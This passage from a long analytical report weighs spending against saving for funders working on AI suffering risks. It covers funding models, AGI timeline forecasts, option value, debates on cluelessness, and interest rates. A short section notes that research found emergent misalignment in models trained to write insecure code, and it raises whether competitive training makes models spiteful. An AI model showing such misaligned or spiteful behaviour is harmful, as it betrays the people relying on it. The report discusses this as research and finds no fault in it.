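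Both stocks also decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as methods go out of date. Influence loses about 25% a year because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind one that doesn't. At that rate, influence halves in under three years. The factor $c$ shrinks as more people compete to influence AI developers. Cook guessed that influence would eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

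Research and influence together determine preparedness, $S$:

$$S=\big(\gamma R^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on research and $\rho$ measures how well one stock can replace the other. If they are poor substitutes, a brilliant safety method is worth little when no company will use it. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}.$$

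This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness does little when failure or success is almost certain, and most when the outcome is in the balance. The constants $l$ and $S_0$ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that makes this total as large as possible:

$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density for AGI arriving at time $t$. The discount rate $d$, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

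Users can add a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. Cook assumed that the alarm would come six months before AGI and that the funder could use only about 10% of the money, because some assets are hard to sell and the funder might suspect a false alarm. The main results leave out the alarm, which raises $U$ by 36% when added. A year's warning with 20% of the money available raises it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer were somewhat surprised that an alarm also makes it better to spend faster beforehand. One possible reason is that they assumed last-minute work would achieve more for a funder who already had research and influence to build on.

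### How much to spend

The best spending rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make AGI go well. Cook and Corlouer defined difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022: 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gains in $U$ over spending 4% every year.

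| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% (2%) |

These gains are relative, so a gain of 39% could mean raising the chance of success from 20% to about 28%. The best schedule is usually only 5–15% better than another simple rule, spending exactly what the investments earn. In their discussion, Cook and Corlouer put the gain over 4% spending at around 30% for the medium case with a 2040 median, twice the figure in their results. The direction of the advice is therefore more trustworthy than the estimated size of the benefit.

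The arrival date of advanced AI matters most in the hard case, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder at the flat bottom of the curve gains little from a small effort. If the funder has decades, it can save until it can afford a large effort, but if it has only eight years, it doesn't have time to save and has to try at once.

Because of the same curve, the best plan also depends on the size of the budget. Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting budget of $4 billion for AI safety. With a tenth of that, the best plan is to save more at first and spend heavily later. Funders of work on suffering risks have much less than $4 billion, which is a reason to spend more slowly than the table suggests, but only if small sums achieve little in their field. If the first few researchers are the most valuable, small funders should spend faster.

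The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The $4 billion input went out of date almost immediately. It came from an estimate that people in effective altruism had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that the movement's capital was growing by 20% a year and that this rate would settle at 8.5%. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though in their tests the best rate stayed above what funders were spending.

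Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. A funder with no strong view about AI would therefore spend more than 3%, but far less than 35%.

A second version of the model replaces money with capacity, which includes skills, trust and people as well as funds. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as adding safety measures to current AI systems. The funder should use up 5–10% of capacity each year at first if the median arrival date for advanced AI is 2030, but at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Training people therefore remains worthwhile for longer than the first model's spending rates might suggest.

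### Objections to the model

Philip Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond. This makes the problem a game and can change the answer, as it did in Trammell's own model of patient and impatient funders. Cook agreed, but thought AI safety funders had similar enough aims to be treated as one. This simplification works even better for suffering risks from AI, which Cook said had essentially one large funder.

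Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the exact results unreliable. One was that the value of spending during a fire alarm depends on the unit of money. Cook meant a lower exponent to represent worse returns. If a funder spends 500 million dollars and counts in millions, an exponent of 0.3 gives 6.5 and an exponent of 0.05 gives 1.4, as intended. If the funder counts in billions, the same spending is 0.5 and the results are 0.81 and 0.97, so the lower exponent gives the higher value. Cook replied that this mistake did not affect the main results, which had no alarm spending and counted in millions. It could still mislead funders who use the model to decide how large an emergency reserve to keep.

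Another reader thought that lowering standards enough to spend so much would clearly be a terrible idea, and tried to work out which assumption was wrong. In the model, more spending always does some good, but in practice funders might run out of good projects, or a movement might get a reputation for wasting money. This objection is serious for work on suffering risks, because there are few trained researchers and a badly chosen project could backfire.

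A reader also doubted the second version of the model because the heaviest use of capacity starts after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. Cook and Corlouer explained that capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI declines. They assumed growth of 40% a year, falling to 20%, which few movements can sustain for long. A field growing more slowly would have less reason to delay using its capacity.

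### Dickens's model and the value of leftover money

Michael Dickens built a simpler model to check whether shorter timelines call for faster spending. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the research is insufficient when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things, and each doubling of that money adds the same amount of value.

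| Median time until AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| One decade | 5% a year at first, then 1–2% |
| About three decades | Rising to a peak of 3% a year |
| A century | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens agreed that funders should spend faster when AGI is closer, but found that the best rate never exceeded 5%. The main reason for the difference is probably that money in Dickens's model is still useful after AGI arrives. An earlier draft assumed it wasn't and found much higher rates, including some decades in which the funder should spend everything. Cook and Corlouer's model also gives no value to money left over at the end. Whether savings would keep their value through an AI transition can therefore matter as much as when AGI arrives.

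The answer also changes when the scarce resource is people. In an example by Dickens, recruitment and training returned 20% a year and the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to put everyone into recruitment and training until 2050 and only then start direct research. That is a poor plan for anyone who thinks AGI could come in 2030. Dickens was also unsure how to represent people who keep working for decades.

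### What a better forecast is worth

Cook next estimated how much a funder would gain by correcting a wrong belief about when advanced AI will arrive. The example compared short timelines (median 2027) with medium timelines (median 2039).

Someone who is certain of the short forecast gains about 40% by learning that the medium one is right and changing plans (35% in the money model and 45% in the capacity model). Someone who makes the opposite correction gains about 20%. Spending too fast does more damage in these models because money and capacity that have been used up can't grow. But Cook thought the 20% was probably too low, because if other funders are spending too little, someone who switches to the short forecast can still fund the good projects those funders missed.

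A small change in a funder's confidence in the short forecast, such as from 40% to 60%, should hardly change their spending plan. Forecasting research is therefore most useful to people who are nearly certain, who may be the least likely to ask for it.

### What would change for suffering risks

Cook and Corlouer allowed users to define success as they liked, including as preventing suffering risks caused by AI. But a chance of success is a poor measure when some failures are vastly worse than others. An AI system that killed everyone and then did very little would count as the same failure as one that kept enormous numbers of minds in misery. A funder concerned with suffering could replace $Q$ with $H(S)$, the suffering to expect at a given level of preparedness, and choose the schedule that makes this total as small as possible:

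$$\int_0^\infty p(t)\,H(S(t))\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

$Q$ always rises with preparedness, but $H$ may not always fall. An AI system with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one with no interest in minds at all. In that case, a moderate amount of safety work could make things worse before further work made them better. Cook and Corlouer mention that a more complex model could include such near misses.

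The dates would also change, because for suffering risks $p(t)$ should describe when lock-in happens, which could be before AGI, if companies build in harmful commitments early, or long afterwards. The 2% discount rate would need to account for value drift, and the returns to spending would probably diminish faster in a field with so few researchers. Nobody appears to have published results with all these changes, so a funder of work on suffering risks can't simply use the rates in Cook and Corlouer's table.

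### A break-even calculation

A one-year version of the break-even rule needs fewer guesses. Let $h$ be the chance that advanced AI arrives in the coming year and $k$ the fraction of their value that savings would keep if it did. With a yearly return of $r$, waiting a year breaks even if leverage grows by

$$\frac{1}{(1+r)\big(1-h(1-k)\big)}-1.$$

Suppose $h$ is 25%, $r$ is 5% and money is worthless after AI arrives. A dollar saved is worth $1.05\times0.75=0.79$ dollars on average, so leverage must grow by 27% to justify waiting. If money instead keeps half its value, the average is $1.05\times0.875=0.92$ dollars, and growth of about 9% is enough. Adding 2% value drift and a 0.5% chance of loss raises these thresholds to about 30% and 12%.

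Leverage can easily grow by 27% in one year if researchers make an important discovery. Sustaining that rate for five years is much harder, because a dollar would then have to prevent 3.3 times as much suffering as it does today. At 9% a year, it would have to prevent only about 1.5 times as much.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Estimates of the chance $h$ now differ by a factor of more than 20. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the much shorter forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

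Their main evidence came from METR's study of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

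Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that doubling the overall pace of AI progress might require AI to make researchers about ten times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which they can't speed up much by working faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup close to that tenfold figure. If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

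METR also tests publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task these models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the best models have reached about 27 hours. At that rate of doubling, they would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in around 22 months.

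The much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, or roughly 1.7% a year until then.

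The gap is even wider than the difference between the dates, because the panel's AGI only has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, not the best experts. But it must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, so an AI transition could be well under way before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

The survey is also older than METR's findings. The panel's median forecasts put the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 at between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached just over three hours in May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, but if this measure also doubled every 3.6 months, AI would have done so around October 2026.

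But there are reasons not to rely wholly on the shorter forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The AI Futures Project's several methods mostly give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but many start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

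Tests may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If AI's performance on real work improved at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only 18 months. But Naam found that the gap is growing, so the delay would be longer.

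Measurement errors in the tests matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Forecasters have also changed direction. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), three AI Futures researchers moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder who completely changed plans each time would have wasted a lot of effort.

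The table applies the break-even calculation to these forecasts. It counts the time until the end of 2027 as one year and assumes a 5% return. The middle row gives equal weight to the expert panel and to a 50% chance, the midpoint of the AI Futures range. A negative number means waiting is better unless leverage falls by more than that amount.

| Forecast | Chance in the next year | Leverage growth needed if money becomes worthless | If money keeps half its value |
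|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 1.7% | −3% | −4% |
| Equal weight to both | 26% | 29% | 9% |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 35% | 47% | 15% |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 65% | 172% | 41% |

Someone who accepts the panel's forecast can save for much the same reasons as in 2020. The panel's dates are a little later than Cook and Corlouer's 2050 case, in which the best spending rates were 5–15% a year. The AI Futures forecast is much shorter than Cook and Corlouer's shortest case, so in their model the best rate would be at least 25–35% a year, provided there were useful projects to fund.

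A funder would need great confidence in the panel to save on the old terms. Even one who gives the AI Futures forecast only a 20% weight faces about an 11% chance that advanced AI arrives in the next year. If money would then be worthless, leverage has to grow by about 7% to justify waiting. If it would instead keep half its value, waiting roughly breaks even at constant leverage.

A funder who gives both forecasts equal weight might spend 25% of its capital in 2027 and then reconsider. If AI has not arrived by the end of that year, the weight on the AI Futures forecast should fall from a half to about a third. If that forecast still implied a 50% chance of arrival in the following year, the combined chance would be about 18%, and the leverage growth needed would fall from 29% to 16%. After two years of spending at 25%, the funder would still have about 62% of its original capital, enough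 to spend more slowly if the panel turned out to be right.

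## 2024–2026: Whether to learn by waiting or by acting

A funder that reviews its spending at the end of 2027 will know more about how soon advanced AI is coming. It may also know more about which projects reduce suffering risks and which make them worse. The funder will learn some of this whatever it does, but some can be learned only if somebody tries things.

### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but can't restore the wilderness after developing it. They showed that waiting can be right even when development looks better on average, because new information might change the decision. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The option value of waiting is the gain from postponing an irreversible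 choice until more is known, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

Suppose an intervention has a 60% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 40% chance of causing 10. Acting now is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$. Someone who first finds out for certain whether the intervention helps will go ahead only if it does, which is worth $0.6\times10=6$. But if only a share $s$ of the opportunity remains by then, waiting is worth $6s$, so it is better than acting now if $s$ is more than a third.

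Real evidence is less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, there is a 48% chance that it correctly favours the intervention and an 8% chance that it wrongly favours it. Following the study is worth $4.8-0.8=4$, so more than half of the opportunity must remain for waiting to be better than acting now. For any accuracy $q$ above 60%, following the study is worth $10q-4$.

| Accuracy of the study | Value of waiting if nothing is lost | Share of the opportunity that must remain |
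|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | All of it |
| 70% | 3 | 67% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 5 | 40% |
| 100% | 6 | 33% |

A study that is right only 60% of the time has no value here, because even a bad result wouldn't make the intervention look worse than doing nothing.

How long a donor can justify waiting depends on the AI forecasts. Suppose advanced AI would end the opportunity, and its chance of arriving stays at 26% a year, the figure from weighting the AI Futures Project and the expert panel equally. After two years there is a 55% chance that the opportunity is still open, which is high enough to justify waiting for the 80% accurate study. After three years the chance is 41%, and the study would have to be about 90% accurate. After four years it is 30%, too low to justify waiting even for a perfectly accurate study. At the panel's own 1.7% a year, the donor could wait 40 years for the 80% accurate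 study.

The choice also depends on how much harm the intervention could do. If it would cause 20 units of suffering in the bad case, acting now is worth −2, while waiting for the 80% accurate study is worth 3.2 times whatever share remains. Acting at once is then worse than not acting at all, however near the deadline is. This case is important because many people who work on suffering risks fear that a mistake could do more harm than a success would do good.

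The comparison with wild land is imperfect because leaving the land alone keeps both choices open, while an altruist who does nothing may lose the chance to act when lock-in comes. Waiting can therefore be irreversible too, and an intervention that delayed lock-in might preserve more choices than doing nothing.

### Deciding when an intervention is ready

In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made this problem a research agenda called "strategic readiness". It wanted to find out when and how interventions reliably reduce suffering risks. Its planned methods included scenario planning, modelling the effects of interventions, and "nearcasting", which means forecasting on the assumption that the AI transition begins in a world much like today's.

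For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to study how its work on AI personas and safe Pareto improvements could backfire. It also planned to watch for real-world developments that would show when it was safe to act on that work. Most of the research isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which developments CLR is watching for or whether any have already happened. This makes it hard to tell whether CLR is waiting for a particular signal or simply hesitating.

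One public result is the researcher Anni Leskelä's distinction between two kinds of robustness. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, published in November 2025, DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust if the argument for it doesn't depend on things that are unusually hard to estimate, such as undiscovered ways of backfiring. DiGiovanni calls the thing an intervention tries to change its target variable. Outcome robustness means that changing the target variable in the intended direction would do more good than harm. Implementation robustness means that the intervention would change it in that direction, without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

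Keeping AI from taking control away from people may lack outcome robustness, because the work could succeed completely and still leave more suffering than if it had failed. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether space settlement by people would be better than settlement by misaligned AI. Someone who wants to reduce suffering would have to compare a human civilisation that might include sadists and spread wild animals to other planets with an AI that might run enormous numbers of simulations of suffering minds.

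Promoting SPIs may have the opposite problem. AI systems that used SPIs to settle disputes would probably cause less suffering, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them. For example, a company might build in a crude version that rival systems don't trust, then treat the problem as solved. DiGiovanni similarly worries that AI safety work in general could make companies complacent about the systems they are building.

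Even an unlikely side effect can make an intervention do more harm than good. In *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni imagines an intervention that makes a future run by benevolent people 10 percentage points more likely and a future run by malevolent people 1 percentage point more likely. Both increases reduce the chance of a future run by a rogue AI. Suppose the benevolent future contains 1 unit of suffering and the rogue AI future contains 3. The intended effect then prevents $0.10\times2=0.2$ units. The side effect adds only 0.07 units if the malevolent future contains 10, but 0.97 if it contains 100, which is nearly five times what the intended effect prevents. Harm and benefit are equal at 23 units, and nobody knows how to estimate the suffering in a malevolent future that precisely.

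The best way to learn depends partly on what is uncertain. A trial at one company could test whether its engineers implement a bargaining procedure properly. But no trial today could show whether people or AI systems would cause more suffering after settling space, so reducing doubts about outcomes calls for theoretical research or waiting until more is known about AI systems and the people who control them.

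### When nobody can compare strategies

DiGiovanni has also made a much more radical argument. People are unaware of many consequences of their actions. Some have never occurred to anyone, and others are known only through vague descriptions. For instance, "misaligned AI settles space" covers futures with almost no suffering and futures with more than anyone can imagine.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. It concerns impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live.

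1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of you, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is vague enough, you have no reason to expect that the action's value would be higher, lower or the same.
3. For any two actions, people's understanding is in fact that vague.

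It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action over another. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown benefits and unknown harms should cancel out, because people have some evidence about what they are missing. Altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good action into a bad one, and each discovery should affect what they expect to find next. These clues point in different directions, and there is no reason to think they balance exactly.

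DiGiovanni therefore represents an action's expected value as a range instead of a single number. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every plausible set of probabilities, a standard called the maximality rule. A small improvement often doesn't change whether two actions can be ranked. For example, an action worth between −5 and 10 units can't be ranked against doing nothing, and it still can't if a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit raises the range to −4 to 11.

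A reader of *Cluelessness* rejected the argument because they thought probabilities should always be single numbers. Anyone who agrees can use the option-value calculation unchanged, but others need to know whether it still works when probabilities are ranges.

### Whether the argument undermines saving and research

Saving money and doing research seem to be the right choices for a confused altruist. DiGiovanni accepts that they may be right for people who agree with the first two premises but think the third does not apply to cautious steps.

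Waiting can still have option value when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose the intervention from the earlier example has between a 40% and a 70% chance of helping, and nobody can narrow this range. Acting now is then worth between −2 and 4 units, so the maximality rule can't rank it against doing nothing. But if a perfect answer will arrive while 80% of the opportunity remains, waiting is better than acting now by between 1.6 and 5.2 units. Waiting passes DiGiovanni's test because it is better at every probability in the range.

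That result assumes that waiting has no important side effects. If side effects could be worth anything from −3 to 3 units, waiting might be anywhere from 1.4 units worse than acting now to 8.2 units better, so neither option ranks above the other. DiGiovanni objects to saving and research on these grounds. A person who saves money for future opportunities might inspire others to save too, including someone who would otherwise have funded urgent work that turned out to be highly valuable. A person who spends an evening studying which interventions are robust, instead of reflecting on virtue ethics, might later attempt something worse than they would have otherwise.

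Building a movement or seeking influence over AI companies has larger side effects. DiGiovanni notes that helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values, but rushing might also make misaligned AI more likely.

The examples about saving and studying seem far-fetched. DiGiovanni expects this reaction and replies that people give too much weight to the consequences they intend. A small influence on lock-in could matter more than everything a saver meant to achieve. Still, it is hard to believe that nobody could have an impartial reason to learn more. The EA Forum post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that learning works in broadly similar ways in many fields, and asks why it should stop being useful when the aim is to help everyone.

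The post also acknowledges that, with imprecise probabilities, new information can leave someone less sure than before, an effect called dilation. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed but you haven't seen the result, and there is also some claim whose probability you can't estimate at all. Somebody tells you that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability of heads was exactly 50%, but now it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Waiting for more information about the far future could have the same effect.

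Even if DiGiovanni's argument is right, it doesn't favour waiting over acting. Spending money now also has side effects that nobody can estimate, so both patient and urgent strategies lose their impartial justification. Ordinary compassion might then favour acting soon, because nobody can relieve today's suffering later. Magnus Vinding points out in a comment that we would rightly help a stranger in torment without knowing whether this reduces total suffering, and DiGiovanni answers him in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*.

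DiGiovanni doesn't think the problem has to be permanent, and in a question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2026), attributed it mostly to theory that nobody has developed yet. But that gives savers little encouragement if the theory takes a century to develop and lock-in comes in ten years.

### Vinding's replies

Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, argued for a more hopeful view three years before DiGiovanni's critique of saving and research. *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (Vinding, 2022) uses the example of chess, where players can't predict how a game will unfold but know that they shouldn't lose pieces without good reason. Politicians and engineers also find useful strategies without being able to foresee events in detail.

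Vinding accepts that trying to help all sentient beings involves more uncertainty than trying to win a game. But he sees no reason why uncertainty about strategies should grow as fast as uncertainty about outcomes. In many video games, gathering resources and information would remain a good plan however large the game became. Vinding recommends building the movement to reduce suffering, persuading people to care more about suffering, and promoting cooperation. He also warns that too much hesitation has downsides.

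Chess players learned their rules of thumb from huge numbers of finished games, whereas nobody has seen the outcome of even one AI transition. DiGiovanni makes a related objection to Tomasik's suggestion that an altruist in 1800 could have done well by promoting peace, wisdom and reflection. DiGiovanni agrees that this would probably have helped people over the next two centuries, but thinks it is weak evidence about a future shaped by superintelligent AI. Even on Earth, the resulting stability may have helped factory farming to grow, so the strategy looks less successful when animals are counted.

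In August 2026, Vinding answered DiGiovanni directly in an essay competition with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding 2026). He argues that one action can be better than another *to some degree* even if it is not better under every set of probabilities. Suppose an action could help beings who would otherwise be tortured for life. At worst, it would lengthen their torture by a nanosecond in expectation, and at best it would spare them completely. The maximality rule can't rank this action above doing nothing, which Vinding finds implausible.

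One of his suggested measures compares an action with doing nothing. If its expected value lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, its degree of betterness is

$$D=\frac{L+U}{U-L}.$$

The score is close to 1 if nearly all of the range is positive, close to −1 if nearly all of it is negative, and 0 if the two sides are equal. Small improvements affect the score. For example, an action worth between −5 and 10 scores 0.33, and adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 raises that to 0.47.

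Vinding thinks this approach supports doing research and building up flexible resources, such as money and capable people. Past discoveries have overturned the case for specific interventions more often than the case for learning and saving, and flexible resources will help people act on the next discovery.

DiGiovanni replied that the ends of the range may be too vague to calculate even a degree of betterness. The intervention that helps both benevolent and malevolent people shows why this is a serious problem. If the malevolent future contains between 10 and 100 units of suffering, the intervention is worth between −0.77 and 0.13, and $D$ is −0.71. If the upper limit is 30 instead, the range is −0.07 to 0.13, and $D$ is 0.30. Lowering the estimate of the worst case thus turns a fairly strong objection into mild support. Vinding's measure is more useful when people can roughly agree on the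 worst case, which is often the hardest thing to estimate for suffering risks.

Another judge objected that a related measure for comparing any two actions can reverse their ranking when the same background consequences are added to both. Vinding answered that the maximality rule has worse flaws. The essay shared second place among 76 entries, but Aldred (2026) reported in *Results* that the competition hadn't significantly changed the judges' minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, had all written about cluelessness before, so their verdict shouldn't settle the matter for anyone else.

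One commenter noted that technology can make the same project far cheaper later, while some opportunities vanish in the meantime. Vinding replied that deep uncertainty tentatively favours research and flexible resources, since a rare opportunity is of little use to people who don't know how to act on it. But he added that the most urgent opportunity today could be a form of capacity building. Someone who accepts his view would therefore have more reason to train researchers now than to leave all their money in an index fund.

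### What waiting can teach

The same commenter warned against counting on future progress that depends on today's work. But even if people who work on suffering risks do nothing for the next two years, they will learn whether one AI company leads or several compete, whether AI systems can inspect each other's programs, and how much governments intervene. These facts could change which interventions are worth trying. For example, SPIs matter less if a single system ends up controlling everything on Earth, unless it later deals with rivals elsewhere.

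It is harder to decide whether to wait for AI research assistants. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk thought that much of its impact might come from using assistants as capable as people in its research. It expected AI companies to put a lot of effort into automating engineering but less into assistants for conceptual and strategic research. If so, a group that waits will get help with programming without paying to develop it, but help with the questions that matter most to the group could arrive late.

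Capable assistants might also arrive only a few months before lock-in. People would then have little time to check the assistants' answers, and only people who already understand the subject could check them. Researchers can prepare by writing down their open questions and collecting solved problems to test the assistants on. This takes little effort and would remain useful even if the assistants took ten years to arrive.

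### What only action can teach

Waiting will not reveal how an AI company would respond to a proposal that nobody has made. The company might object to the cost, fear legal trouble or misunderstand the idea. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to turn its work on SPIs into practical requests and to get comments from contacts at AI companies. Those comments could reveal an obstacle that researchers had missed in years of theoretical work.

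Someone also has to run experiments on AI models. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, for instance, only because they trained models to write insecure code. But people concerned with suffering risks needn't always run the experiments themselves, since large AI companies study misaligned behaviour for their own reasons and have much more computing power. A small group learns most by testing what others are likely to neglect, such as whether competitive training makes models spiteful.

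Experimental results also go out of date. A test on a 2026 model may reveal little about a 2029 model with a different design, so a group that expects a long wait should spend more on methods it can reuse than on measuring one model in great detail. If the AI transition begins in 2027, results from current models are much more relevant.

### Small trials and lasting damage

A small trial can provide information while most of the money stays in reserve. Suppose the original intervention has a 60% chance of helping, and a donor funds a tenth of it now as a trial. After a year, the trial shows with 80% accuracy whether to continue, but there is a 26% chance that AI ends the opportunity before then. The trial itself is worth $0.1\times2=0.2$ and the chance to continue is worth $0.9\times0.74\times4=2.66$, for a total of about 2.9, compared with 2 for acting immediately at full scale.

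But even a small trial can do serious damage. A clumsy first proposal might lead AI companies to dismiss a serious problem as science fiction, and a public warning that proved false could discredit later ones. An early framing can also persist. If officials first hear of suffering risks as a question about whether chatbots have feelings, they may assign responsibility for conflict between AI systems to the wrong department, or to no one. A published description of an effective threat might even help someone carry it out.

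The table adds this possibility to the example. In the last column, a harmful intervention also does 8 units of lasting damage to the field once anyone tries it, even on a small scale.

| Plan | Value without lasting damage | Value with lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| Act now at full scale | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Run a small trial, then decide | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Wait a year for somebody else's 80% accurate study | 3.0 | 2.5 |
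| Wait a year, learn nothing, then decide | 1.5 | 0 |

If someone else's study is coming anyway, waiting is slightly better than running a trial when a failed trial would do no lasting damage, and much better when it would. If no study is coming, a trial is the best plan when failure would do no lasting damage, but it is better not to act at all when it would. A donor's choice therefore depends on who else is likely to produce the evidence, and on whether a smaller trial would do less harm if it failed.

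Some trials are nearly reversible. A researcher can discuss a proposal privately with a few engineers before approaching the company's leaders, or test a training method on a small model without releasing it. A funder can offer a one-year grant without promising to renew it. Each carries some risk, since engineers talk to colleagues and a grant can draw a researcher away from better work, but each is far easier to reverse than a public campaign or a rule built into a widely used AI system.

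## 2024–2026: Whether money would keep its influence through an AI transition

A donor who pays for a small trial and keeps the rest in reserve is counting on the reserve being useful later. The one-year break-even calculation assumed that savings would either become worthless when advanced AI arrived or keep half their value. To replace those guesses, a donor needs to know whether savings would grow, whether their owners would keep them, whether the money could still buy anything that prevents suffering, and whether a fund would keep its share of the world's wealth. A fund could do well on some of these and badly on others; for example, it might grow enormously but have nothing left to influence.

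### Interest rates and the return on savings

Fast growth should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the reasoning in a forum post. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect to be dead next year have little reason to save either. Good and catastrophic forecasts about AI should therefore both push rates up. The standard formula is

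$$r=\rho+\sigma g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is economic growth. The term $\rho$ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the risk of death, and $\sigma$ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

At 31% a year, savings would grow 15-fold in ten years. But an economy growing at 30% a year would be 14 times as large by then, so the saver would gain only about 8% relative to the economy, slightly less than the 10% gain at the ordinary rates in the example.

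Savers could also lose money if real interest rates rose. A rise from 2.5% to 6% would cut the price of a bond that pays a single sum in 30 years by about 63%. Chow and colleagues add that higher rates could lower share prices even if AI made companies more profitable, because investors would value distant profits less.

At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, altruists could borrow cheaply and spend the money at once, which is the opposite of a patient strategy.

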